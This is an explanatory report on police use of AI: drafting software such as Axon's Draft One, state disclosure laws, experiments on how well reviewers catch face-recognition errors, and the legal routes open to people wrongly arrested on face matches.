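Thorne also distinguishes checking a draft from reading it. Someone who reads a draft and finds it reasonable has tested only whether it is plausible, and language models are very good at producing plausible text. To check a case summary, an officer has to go back to the interview recording and the witness statements, which takes some of the time the software was meant to save.

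The pause is unlikely to last, because Police.AI is itself developing tools to prepare and quality-check case files, with pilots due in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. These tools aren't necessarily inconsistent with the pause. A tool built for case files could save every draft and link each sentence to its source, which doesn't happen when a detective uses a chatbot privately. Whether the new tools will do this matters more than the quality of their writing.

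### Software that drafts the report

American police can already buy software that drafts their reports. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched the best-known product, Draft One, in 2024. An officer records an incident on her body camera. The software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative within seconds. The officer edits the draft, confirms that it is accurate and submits it under her name.

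The model works from sound, so it leaves out whatever nobody mentioned. If a man silently put his hand in his pocket, the officer has to add that herself. She may also learn to describe events aloud for the microphone. A draft based on her saying "he's reaching for something" will then look as though it comes from an independent recording.

The model can also include too much. TechSpot describes a case in Utah in which the software picked up the sound of a Disney film playing nearby and wrote in a report that an officer had turned into a frog. Someone noticed the error before anyone submitted the report.

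Axon has tried to make officers read the drafts. Draft One leaves gaps in brackets that they must fill in or delete, and departments can choose to have it insert absurd sentences for them to find. These features help stop officers from signing without reading, but they don't check whether an officer compared the draft with what happened. An officer who would catch an absurd sentence is much less likely to notice that "he pulled his arm away" has become "he resisted", which could support a criminal charge.

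It can be hard to find out what an officer changed in an AI-written draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep its original drafts. An Axon manager had said the company deliberately chose this because stored drafts would create more disclosure work for police and prosecutors. This is a poor reason, because the extra work would come mainly from defence lawyers requesting drafts they have good cause to want.

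### Does it save time?

The main argument for the software is that it saves officers time on paperwork, which they could spend on patrol. Ian Adams and colleagues tested whether it saves time in *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial covering 755 reports by 85 officers in the patrol division of a medium-sized American police department. AI assistance made no significant difference to how long officers took to write a report. An analysis of about 6,000 reports from a full year gave the same result.

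The trial covered one department and an early version of the technology, so other forces might get better results. It also measured time but not quality. Officers may have spent less time typing and more time correcting the draft, in which case the lack of an overall time saving would be fairly reassuring. Large savings in a later trial could mean that officers had stopped checking the drafts.

### Ferguson's argument

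The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson is more concerned with how courts use the reports than with speed. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), he points out that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, judges to decide whether police had probable cause and whether to hold someone before trial, and defence lawyers to advise clients on plea deals.

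Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so nobody questions the officer under oath. In a minor case, the officer's report may be almost all the evidence anyone examines. Ferguson worries that errors could enter an AI-drafted report through the transcription, the model's training or the company's instructions to the model, none of which the officer can see. The officer fills in the gaps in the draft, and the finished report becomes the official grounds for suspecting someone.

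Reports that officers write unaided are not very reliable either. Officers forget things, justify themselves and reuse stock phrases, as the immigration officers in Oregon did when they copied and pasted their reasons for arrests. A draft based on a recording may well capture what a suspect said more accurately than an officer's memory, but it has no such advantage in describing what the officer saw or why it made her suspicious. A department could sensibly let software supply the dialogue and require officers to write their observations and reasons themselves.

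Some prosecutors have preferred a complete ban. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which covers Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. The office worried, among other things, that an officer might unknowingly certify something false. That could also damage the officer's credibility as a witness in later cases.

### The laws of Utah and California

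Utah's SB 180, in force since May 2025, requires a notice on any police report that an officer wrote wholly or partly with generative AI. The author must also certify that they have read the report and reviewed it for accuracy. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, is stricter. It requires:

- a statement on the report that the officer used AI, including the name of the program
- the officer's signature, confirming that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true
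- the first AI draft, which the department must keep for as long as it keeps the final report
- a record of who used the AI and of any footage or audio it worked from

The signatures make it harder for an officer to blame the software, since she has vouched for every sentence, but they don't make her better at finding errors. A defence lawyer can learn from the notice that software wrote some of the text, but not which parts.

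California's rule on drafts is more useful because it lets the lawyer compare the first draft with the final report. If the sentence about the waistband appears only in the final report, the officer added it. If it was already in the first draft, the software wrote it, and the lawyer can ask the officer whether she remembers seeing it. This can't show whether she confirmed an unchanged sentence or skimmed past it, so the lawyer would still need the footage. Neither law requires an officer to write down what she remembers before she reads the draft, which would be the best evidence of what she knew without it.

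England and Wales have no equivalent statute, but an older rule may partly fill the gap. Under the code of practice on disclosure in criminal cases, police must keep draft witness statements if their content differs from the final version. This rule seems to cover drafts written by a chatbot.

All these rules work best with software that the police control. A department can set its own system to save every draft, but it can't do that for a chatbot on a detective's phone. A detective who uses one against the rules is also unlikely to add a notice disclosing it.

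## How often people catch the machine's errors

When people doubt an AI tool, police forces tend to respond that an officer checks its output. Researchers have measured how well people do this kind of checking, mostly with photographs of faces, because they know the right answers in advance.

The result of a check depends on how often the AI is wrong (*e*), how often the reviewer misses the mistake and accepts a wrong output (*m*), and how often she spoils a correct output by rejecting it (*s*). The share of cases that end in a wrong action is:

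(*e* × *m*) + ((1 − *e*) × *s*)

Suppose software proposes 1,000 face matches and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewer accepts 20 of the wrong ones, so *m* is 40%. She also rejects 38 of the 950 correct ones, so *s* is 4%. That makes 58 wrong actions, whereas accepting every match would have produced 50.

The reviewer may still be worth having. Without her, police would have pursued 50 innocent people. With her they pursue 20, but they also fail to follow up 38 correct leads. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what police do with a match and how serious the crimes are, and the formula can't settle it. But a force needs to know both *m* and *s* to weigh these effects, and it can't work out either from an agreement rate like the 95% reported for Spanish risk ratings.

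### Hard cases are often hard for both

Multiplying a reviewer's general error rate by the AI's error rate gives the rate at which both will be wrong only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both err mostly on blurred pictures and lookalikes, the reviewer is least reliable on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

In this invented example, the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and most of its errors are in the hard ones.

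| Cases | Number | Wrong AI outputs | Chance the reviewer misses a wrong output | Wrong outputs she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 9 | 10% | about 1 |
| Hard | 100 | 41 | 70% | about 29 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 59% | about 30 |

If a trainer planted wrong outputs at random among the 1,000 cases, the reviewer would miss 16% of them. The trainer would then expect her to miss about eight of the AI's own 50 errors, but she would miss about 30.

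With real faces, people and software find some of the same pairs difficult, but not all of them. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared people's ratings of how alike two faces looked with a modern algorithm's scores. For pairs that showed the same person, the correlation was about 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Software sometimes matches two people who look obviously different to a human, even a man and a woman, and a reviewer should catch those mistakes easily.

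The overlap may also matter less than the arithmetic suggests. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers placed the software's errors on face pairs that people found either easy or hard. The researchers were surprised that people did equally well with the software's help in both conditions. One possible reason is that the software's verdict changes how people see the faces, so they lose some of their advantage on the easy pairs.

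### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

The most realistic test of candidate lists comes from passport work. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) had commercial software search a database of more than a million passport photographs for matches to real Australian ones. Each participant saw a photograph with eight candidates and had to pick the matching candidate or say there was no match. Half the lists contained a match. In the main experiment, people had 18 seconds per list.

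| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers, who check such lists daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers had been in their jobs for eight years on average and did no better than people who had never seen the software. Length of service made no difference within either professional group. The examiners did much better. They were as likely as the others to overlook the right person but much less likely to pick the wrong one, a difference that matters for police. Only seven examiners took part, though, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training or natural talent explained the gap.

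Talent may partly explain how often people catch the machine's errors. Mueller and colleagues report that "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, also do reliably well at matching the faces of strangers.

The 2015 study used an early version of a product from Cognitec, whose algorithm the British police database also uses. The study's human error rates are not out of date just because face recognition has improved enormously since then. White and colleagues thought people did so badly partly because the software could search a huge database for strangers who looked like the target, and a better algorithm is better at finding those lookalikes.

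Two recent experiments tested how other information on the screen affects people's judgments. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 American adults a surveillance image of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent lookalikes. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which appeared on the screen. Participants rated whichever face had the 98 as most similar to the robber, but when they had to identify the robber, they chose the three candidates about equally often.

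In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with short, random biographical notes. People most often misidentified the candidate whose note mentioned previous convictions for similar crimes. This is worrying for police, whose databases consist largely of people they have arrested before. The participants were not very attentive, however. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item quiz about what they had just seen, and a detective working on a real case would presumably take more care.

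The number of people who chose anyone may matter more than the effect of the scores. In the first task, 110 of the 149 named one of the three innocent men, although "none of them" was an option.

Italian researchers, some of them from the police, rebuilt the screen of the national police's search tool and tested 180 untrained people on lists of 50 faces. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the similarity percentages made no significant difference to accuracy, but the layout did. When the right person was absent, people wrongly picked somebody from 28% of lists that showed eight faces at a time, and from about 40% of lists that showed four or one. Rearranging a screen costs very little, so this would be worth repeating with working officers. Although participants could reopen the target's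 picture to compare, they had to memorise it for five seconds before they saw the list, which isn't how an investigator works.

### Seeing the verdict first

Reviewers usually know what the software concluded before they look at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how this affects their judgement. They gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet of face pairs. Some booklets had no labels. In the others, each pair was labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. The researchers had assigned these labels regardless of whether they were correct.

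Volunteers mistook two different people for one person 25% of the time when the pair was labelled "same person", 17% of the time when it was labelled "different people", and 19% of the time when it had no label. The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart.

The effect is real but not huge, since volunteers still declined to endorse a false "same person" label three times in four. But the labels were no more accurate than chance, and a reviewer who knows her software is nearly always right has more reason to follow it.

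The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a person or a computer, even though the volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications more than a computer's. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a match is therefore influenced in the same way as one who knows the software's result. The two colleagues who approved the choice of Porcha Woodruff would have provided stronger evidence if each had picked from the list without knowing whom the investigator had chosen.

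A wrong verdict from the system can make people less accurate than no verdict. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people generally did better on pairs of faces that the system had left "unresolved" than on pairs it had labelled wrongly. The verdict also sways people more when the pictures are harder to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that it had more influence when the faces were masked. The same is probably true when a robber wears a scarf and cap.

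The study that best fits the formula is *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, by Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025). They showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants first decided alone whether each pair matched, then saw a simulated system's verdict and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers set the system to be right on 72 pairs and wrong on six, and truthfully told participants that it was 92.3% accurate.

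People were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% with the system, but they would have been right 92.3% of the time if they had always copied its verdict. Its verdicts led them to correct 1,513 wrong answers and to abandon 138 right ones.

People using the system gave wrong answers 21.1% of the time, while the system alone was wrong 7.7% of the time. Even if people accepted every one of its errors, at least 13.4 of those 21.1 percentage points came from rejecting its correct verdicts. In this experiment, rejecting correct verdicts (*s*) therefore caused more wrong answers than accepting errors (*m*). The published figures imply that *m* was also high, with people accepting roughly 60% to 80% of the system's errors.

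Time pressure made people rely on the system more. The researchers had also expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's errors, but the results did not clearly show this. With only two errors at each speed, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect, so it is weak evidence that an officer with a few seconds to assess a live alert would catch errors as often as one with more time.

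None of these face experiments tested serving police officers. Mueller and colleagues call for a study of police and border staff, who know the consequences of a mistake and may be more careful than members of the public paid a few pounds to take part online.

### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

People often miss things that rarely happen. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only one pair in ten was. They missed more because they had got used to saying "same", not because the faces were harder.

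Accurate software can make its errors harder to catch. A reviewer who has confirmed 99 correct matches has good reason to expect the next to be correct, and she has had little practice at rejecting matches. The remaining errors also tend to be the most convincing lookalikes, because improving the software removes the more obvious ones.

A more accurate system can be safer overall even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an upgrade cuts wrong outputs from 10% to 1%, while the reviewer's miss rate doubles from 25% to 50%. The wrong outputs she accepts fall from 25 per 1,000 searches to five. But if the improvement leads the force to run ten times as many searches, the number accepted rises to 50, twice as many as before the upgrade.

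A reviewer's needless rejections also matter more when the system is rarely wrong. If it makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who rejects 2% of the correct ones makes about 20 mistakes.

Mueller and colleagues tried to re-create these conditions. They used 160 pairs, only 16 of them mismatches, and an algorithm that got every pair right. They told participants, all Londoners, that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Nobody scored 100%, because people kept overruling it. One group saw only the verdict, "match" or "mismatch", and another saw the similarity score behind it. The two groups were equally good at telling the pairs apart, but the verdict group was more inclined to answer "match", a dangerous bias when mismatches are rare. People who saw the scores were more cautious on pairs that scored near the cutoff between match and mismatch.

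Mueller's result seems to favour showing officers the score, although Stewart and Kukucka found that scores distort how similar faces look. The results are compatible because Mueller used real scores, whereas Stewart and Kukucka used random ones. A score probably helps when it carries information and misleads otherwise. Officers would also need to know the threshold, as Mueller's participants did.

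### Advice that officers already agree with

It is harder to test whether people catch errors in risk scores and patrol recommendations than in face matches, because there is often no known right answer. The best experiment with serving police, reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), gave 124 Dutch officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The researchers varied whether the system's recommendation agreed with the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation.

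Officers trusted and followed the advice when it confirmed what they already thought, but tended to stick with their own judgement when it didn't. Explanations made no difference.

This is partly good news, because it means officers don't obey a computer blindly. An officer with sound instincts would reject a bad recommendation that contradicted them. But she would accept a bad recommendation that matched her hunch, and ignore a good one that might have corrected a prejudice. Her miss rate could therefore be low for errors that surprise her but very high for errors that suit her, as the invented West Ham match suited commanders in the West Midlands.

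Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for officials following advice when it fits a stereotype about a group. In one of their Dutch experiments, 904 participants showed this pattern whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, in which case the effect could return as they forget it.

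In American experiments on risk assessments, Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed people an algorithm's predictions about criminal defendants and asked for their own. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that the algorithm's advice made people more accurate, but that they were usually wrong when they departed from it, and that race influenced how they used it. Green and Chen later found that showing people a risk score made them give risk more weight relative to other considerations, without realising it. An officer who sees a high score could therefore come to see the decision as more about risk, even if she rejects the score itself.

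Explaining the software's advice does not necessarily improve people's decisions. A study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), tested explanations using text, pictures or both on retired police officers and members of the public. Combining the two made the retired officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes the goal as "appropriate reliance", in which an officer neither stubbornly rejects advice nor complacently accepts it. An explanation that raises trust in good and bad advice alike does not help her achieve this.

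There seem to be no equivalent figures for AI-written text, such as how many false sentences officers let through. The face-matching experiments are a poor substitute because a reviewer of faces has both pictures in front of her, while an officer reading a draft has to find the recording to check it.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green uses much of the older evidence to criticize how governments regulate algorithms. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world on the role people should play when public bodies use algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

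He finds two flaws in these policies. One is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. An agency can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding someone to approve the output. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and they mostly don't. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score.

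The "meaningful" policies come closest to what critics of rubber-stamping want. According to Green, under these policies reviewers should have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its advice. He objects that most officials in high-stakes jobs already have this authority, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

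The other flaw is that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a bad tool look safe. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's worries remain. He adds that oversight rules move the blame for failures from the leaders who bought the tool to the staff who operate it.

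Green would require an agency to justify a high-stakes tool in two stages before using it. He doesn't want to remove the human and leave the decision to the algorithm.

First, the agency writes a report on whether the tool belongs in the decision. Green would rule out some uses however accurate the tool becomes, including police facial recognition and predictive policing. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can take most decisions that need little judgement, as a speed camera does, but an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In cases between these, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

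If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that they can. Green suggests running laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, to find the obvious problems cheaply, and then with the officials who would use the tool. Monitoring would continue after launch.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and can't use the tool until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, as they do for new regulations.

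### Reviewers who do better

Green's scepticism about reviewers is well founded for untrained people who see a machine's verdict and are allowed to overrule it. The newer face studies support it, using more accurate systems than most of those he cites. But some reviewers and some review arrangements do much better. In one study Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors.

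A police force could gain a lot by testing staff and choosing reviewers by ability, since White and colleagues found that passport officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%. In both Mueller's experiment and *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people who matched faces well on their own also made the best use of the software, which suggests that testing would select the right people.

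Combining judgements can also improve accuracy. P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared forensic examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms on the same faces. Several examiners together did better than one, but the best result came from combining one examiner's answers with those of the best algorithm, David White told Medical Xpress (2018).

This result comes from a different arrangement than most police checks, though people often cite it to show that a human and a machine together do better than either alone. The examiner and the algorithm judged the faces separately, and the researchers then combined their answers mathematically. The examiner never saw the algorithm's answer, so it couldn't sway her and she couldn't overrule it. In the experiments where people saw the system's answer and made the final decision, they did worse than the system alone.

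Green mentions a milder version as promising, in which the reviewer records her own view before seeing the output. Hua's participants did that, and they still abandoned 138 right answers and rejected many correct verdicts. Recording a view first may help, but the gain in Phillips's study came from combining the answers by a fixed rule. A police force could adopt a simple rule of that kind, pursuing a match only if the examiner and the software reach it separately.

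The experiments also leave out the best check police have, which is evidence other than the face. A lookalike is no more likely than any other innocent person to have been at the scene, so this check doesn't get weaker as the software gets better. It could bring *m* in the formula close to zero even for a perfect double. But investigators have to make the check, and inspectors found that in some British cases they had not done enough checking.

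A more basic objection to Green is that his evidence that people override algorithms badly comes mostly from tasks that measure prediction. In a laboratory test with one right answer, rejecting a correct match counts as an error. An officer who accepts that a match is right but decides to give a frail shoplifter a summons instead of arresting him has used her discretion well, and such a test doesn't measure that. Green does value this kind of judgement, and would therefore keep algorithms out of many decisions that depend on it.

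Green's list of forbidden uses also needs a separate argument. He thinks facial recognition would be unjust even with perfect reviewers, because it expands surveillance. A reader could accept all his claims about human error and still reject this one.

### Testing a reviewer before relying on her

Police could adopt Green's demand for evidence before use more easily than the rest of his proposal, but the tests require many cases when errors are rare. To estimate, within about ten percentage points, the share of errors that reviewers miss, a force needs to see how they handle roughly 100 wrong outputs. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, the force would have to follow some 10,000 cases and find out the truth in each.

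As a shortcut, White and colleagues suggest slipping cases with known answers into reviewers' normal work. A police force could do the same with matches it knows are wrong, as long as someone stopped them before officers acted on them. For a fair test, the planted errors would need to be about as rare as real ones and spread over months of ordinary work, because reviewers who got used to seeing errors would catch more of them than usual. They would also need to show lookalikes, since random strangers would be too easy to rule out.

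## Who answers when the decision was wrong

Even a force that tests its reviewers will sometimes arrest an innocent person on a wrong match. A man who spends ten hours in a cell because of such an error can complain about the officer, sue the police or sue the software company. Prosecutors can charge the officer if she committed a crime. If they charge the man, he can ask the court to exclude the evidence.

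| Route | Who has to answer | What someone must prove | What he may learn about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The officer | A breach of professional standards | A summary of the findings, if anyone examined the software |
| Civil claim in England | The chief officer | The force must justify the arrest | Relevant documents and testimony |
| Civil claim in the US | The officer, sometimes the city | He must show that the arrest was unconstitutional | The same, if the case gets that far |
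| Criminal charge | The officer | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including intent | Whatever comes out at trial |
| Exclusion of evidence | The prosecution | Unfairness in England, a breach of the Constitution in the US | Details of the search, if a judge orders disclosure |
| Claim against the vendor | The company | A defect or negligence that caused his arrest | Test results and design documents |

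A complaint is the cheapest route, and an officer can lose her job over it, but the man receives no damages. Complaints are also poorly suited to honest mistakes. If the officer followed a policy that told her to act on alerts, a complaint about her will probably fail even if the policy was poor.

The most severe known consequences have followed incorrect explanations and alleged dishonesty rather than mistaken face matches. The West Midlands chief constable retired after giving Parliament incorrect explanations of an AI-generated claim, and police suspect the Derbyshire detective of fabricating evidence. Nobody in Britain or the United States appears to have faced a criminal charge just for trusting a wrong face match. That seems right, because trusting a wrong match is not in itself the wilful wrongdoing or neglect required for the English offence of misconduct in public office, or the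 wilful violation of someone's rights required for the main American federal offence.

### Suing the police in two countries

In England and Wales, the Police Act 1996 makes the chief officer liable for constables' unlawful acts in the course of their work. Damages come from police funds, so the claimant needn't find out whether the constable can pay. In *Thompson v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1997), the Court of Appeal suggested about £500 for the first hour of unlawful detention and £3,000 for a full day, figures that courts now adjust for inflation. Such sums are unlikely to make a large force change its software.

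The chief officer pays only if a constable acted unlawfully, and an officer who reasonably relied on a wrong record may have acted lawfully. Even then, the person affected may have a claim under data protection law. Police must keep personal data accurate, and a person can claim compensation from a force for damage, including distress, caused by a breach. The claim would concern the match, not what the officer suspected. Such claims appear largely untested for face matches, and a force could argue that its candidate list was accurate because the two pictures did look alike.

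American law starts with the individual officer. Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. Qualified immunity protects an official unless the right was clearly established, which usually requires an earlier case with similar facts. Prosecutors and judges have stronger immunity for their decisions on charges and warrants.

A city can't claim qualified immunity, but it isn't automatically liable for its officers' violations. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count as such a policy if the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk, and courts usually look for a pattern of earlier violations as evidence of that indifference.

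These rules are hardest on the first people a new technology harms. They have no earlier case to show that the right was clearly established, and no pattern to show that the city knew of the problem.

Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that governments, rather than the officers themselves, paid 99.98% of the money claimants recovered in civil rights cases against officers at large American police departments. Immunity for individual officers therefore mostly protects public budgets.

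### How the face-match suits have gone

| Claimant | Main targets | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Detroit, its police chief and a detective | Settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit and a detective | City left the case in November 2024; detective won in August 2025 |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | A detective in Florence, Kentucky | Judge let the case proceed in November 2026 |
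| Robert Dillon | Police in Florida | No reported outcome |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo and a detective | City has asked the judge to dismiss the case |

Williams and Woodruff both brought claims over a poor image, a face search and a line-up in Detroit. Williams sued in April 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, and settled three years later. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Detroit also offered to settle with Woodruff, but they did not reach a deal. The two sides then agreed to drop the city from her case, so the court never decided whether Detroit's own practices had caused her arrest. No ruling appears to have been published on the appeal her lawyer planned.

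Woodruff's claim against the remaining defendant, Detective LaShauntia Oliver, depended on the warrant. A valid warrant normally defeats a claim for false arrest unless the officer lied to get it or recklessly left out something important. Oliver argued that she couldn't be liable because other officers had carried out the arrest. Levy (2025), in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, rejected that argument because Oliver had led the investigation and written the warrant application.

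But Oliver had left out that she had read a record mentioning a tattoo on Woodruff's arm and had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. Judge Levy thought the omission might have been negligent, but not deliberate or reckless. She also did not consider it important enough to undermine the warrant, since the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view.

After two years of litigation, nobody had explained in evidence how the investigator got from 73 candidates to Woodruff. Oliver's lawyers pointed to the investigator's FBI training, but their expert described only the course, not the method he had used. Two colleagues had approved his choice, but Woodruff had still been given no reasons for it that she could dispute.

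Levy wrote in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had immunity even if the face search had undermined the warrant, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her. Fifteen months later, the Kentucky judge refused immunity, at least for now, to Ryan Kilmer, the detective in Osorio's case. ID Tech reports that the judge saw "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

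The two judges' views may be compatible. Osorio alleges that Kilmer had only the match, while Oliver also involved a witness's choice from a line-up. If that is why the judges differed, a detective can gain considerable legal protection by adding a line-up that proves very little.

Dillon's lawyers accuse a Florida detective of more serious omissions. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the detective didn't tell the judge that the probe image was poor or that a number-plate search had indicated Dillon's vehicles were not in the county. The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers. If Dillon's lawyers can prove that the detective knew all this, they will have the evidence of recklessness that Woodruff lacked.

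Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the Nevada police department's liability for a man's arrest depends on training. The arresting officer reportedly admitted that a facial recognition match needed corroboration, which may hurt him and help the department because it suggests that somebody had taught him the rule.

Lipps sued Fargo and a detective in September 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). She alleges that police treated a face match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Before she sued, her lawyer asked seven local, state and federal bodies to provide or preserve documents. KFGO's *Angela Lipps* reports that the county produced some records, while Fargo police refused because their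 investigation was still open.

According to FindLaw, Fargo's police chief has pointed out that the county prosecutor's office applied for the warrant and a judge approved it. Lipps also spent much of her time in jail because she tried to contest extradition. These are fair points about who did what, but they shift blame to a prosecutor and a judge, whom she can hardly sue. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that the city had asked a federal judge to throw out her claim.

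### What the defence can find out

A criminal defendant can sometimes get details that a civil claimant would wait years for. New Jersey prosecutors charged Francisco Arteaga with robbing a shop in 2019. An analyst in New York had matched an image of the robber to Arteaga, and witnesses then picked him from photographs. His lawyers asked how the search had worked, but the trial judge refused their request.

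In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a state appeal court reversed that decision. It ordered prosecutors to provide details including the software's name and error rates, the original image and any edits to it, and the analyst's qualifications. The court reasoned that the defence needed this information to test the search and challenge the identifications that followed. Arteaga reportedly spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, then took a plea deal before his lawyers received the material.

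A Florida appeal court had ruled against disclosure in *Lynch v. State* (2018). Willie Lynch wanted to see the other possible matches from a face search, but the court held that he hadn't shown their pictures would have helped him, which he could hardly have done without seeing them. The New Jersey court avoided this problem by treating the technology's novelty as a reason for disclosure.

Hiding a search can cost prosecutors their evidence, as it did in Qeyeon Tolbert's murder case in Cleveland, though the state has appealed.

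Disclosing the use of AI can also harm the case against a suspect. In *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, Henderson (2026) reports that an Arizona judge found no probable cause to hold a suspected drunk driver after learning that the officer had used AI for the arrest report. The notice let the judge question the report, but it doesn't prove that anything in the report was false. If such notices lose cases, officers will be tempted to leave them out, unless they expect a worse result when somebody discovers the omission.

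None of this helps a man whom police release without charge, because he has no trial at which to demand the candidate list. He may therefore learn less about the mistake if police correct it early.

### Terms that leave the checking to police

He could also sue the company that made the software, but it was the police who decided to arrest him. The company will argue that the police caused the harm by ignoring its instructions. No court appears to have held a facial recognition company liable to someone the police wrongly arrested.

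Facial recognition vendors usually warn police explicitly about the limits of a match. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* says that nearly every user agreement includes a reminder that police should treat matches only as starting points. ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology* says that Clearview AI includes a disclaimer about reliability in its search results. After Lipps's arrest, the maker of the software said that independent corroboration by trained professionals "is required".

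Making police responsible for verification makes sense for facts that only they can check, such as whether a grandmother was in Tennessee in May. But police can't easily check how the algorithm performs on older Black women or whether the default threshold suits a database of 19 million faces. A company that makes police responsible for verifying everything is also making them responsible for how its own product performs.

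The arrested man never agreed to these terms, so they can't take away his rights. They may even help his case against the police, because a detective who has read the warning will struggle to say that a match seemed sufficient for an arrest. Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026) reports that the city's contract includes a warning that the product can't be guaranteed, and that defence lawyers like to quote it in their motions.

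European claimants will soon be in a slightly better position. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets courts order them to disclose evidence. People can claim compensation under it for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, among other losses, but not for detention itself.

### When nobody seems responsible

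Some philosophers doubt that someone is always to blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argues that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. He argues that if a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can do this, so nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Robert Sparrow makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmer may have warned of the risks, the commander did not pick the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

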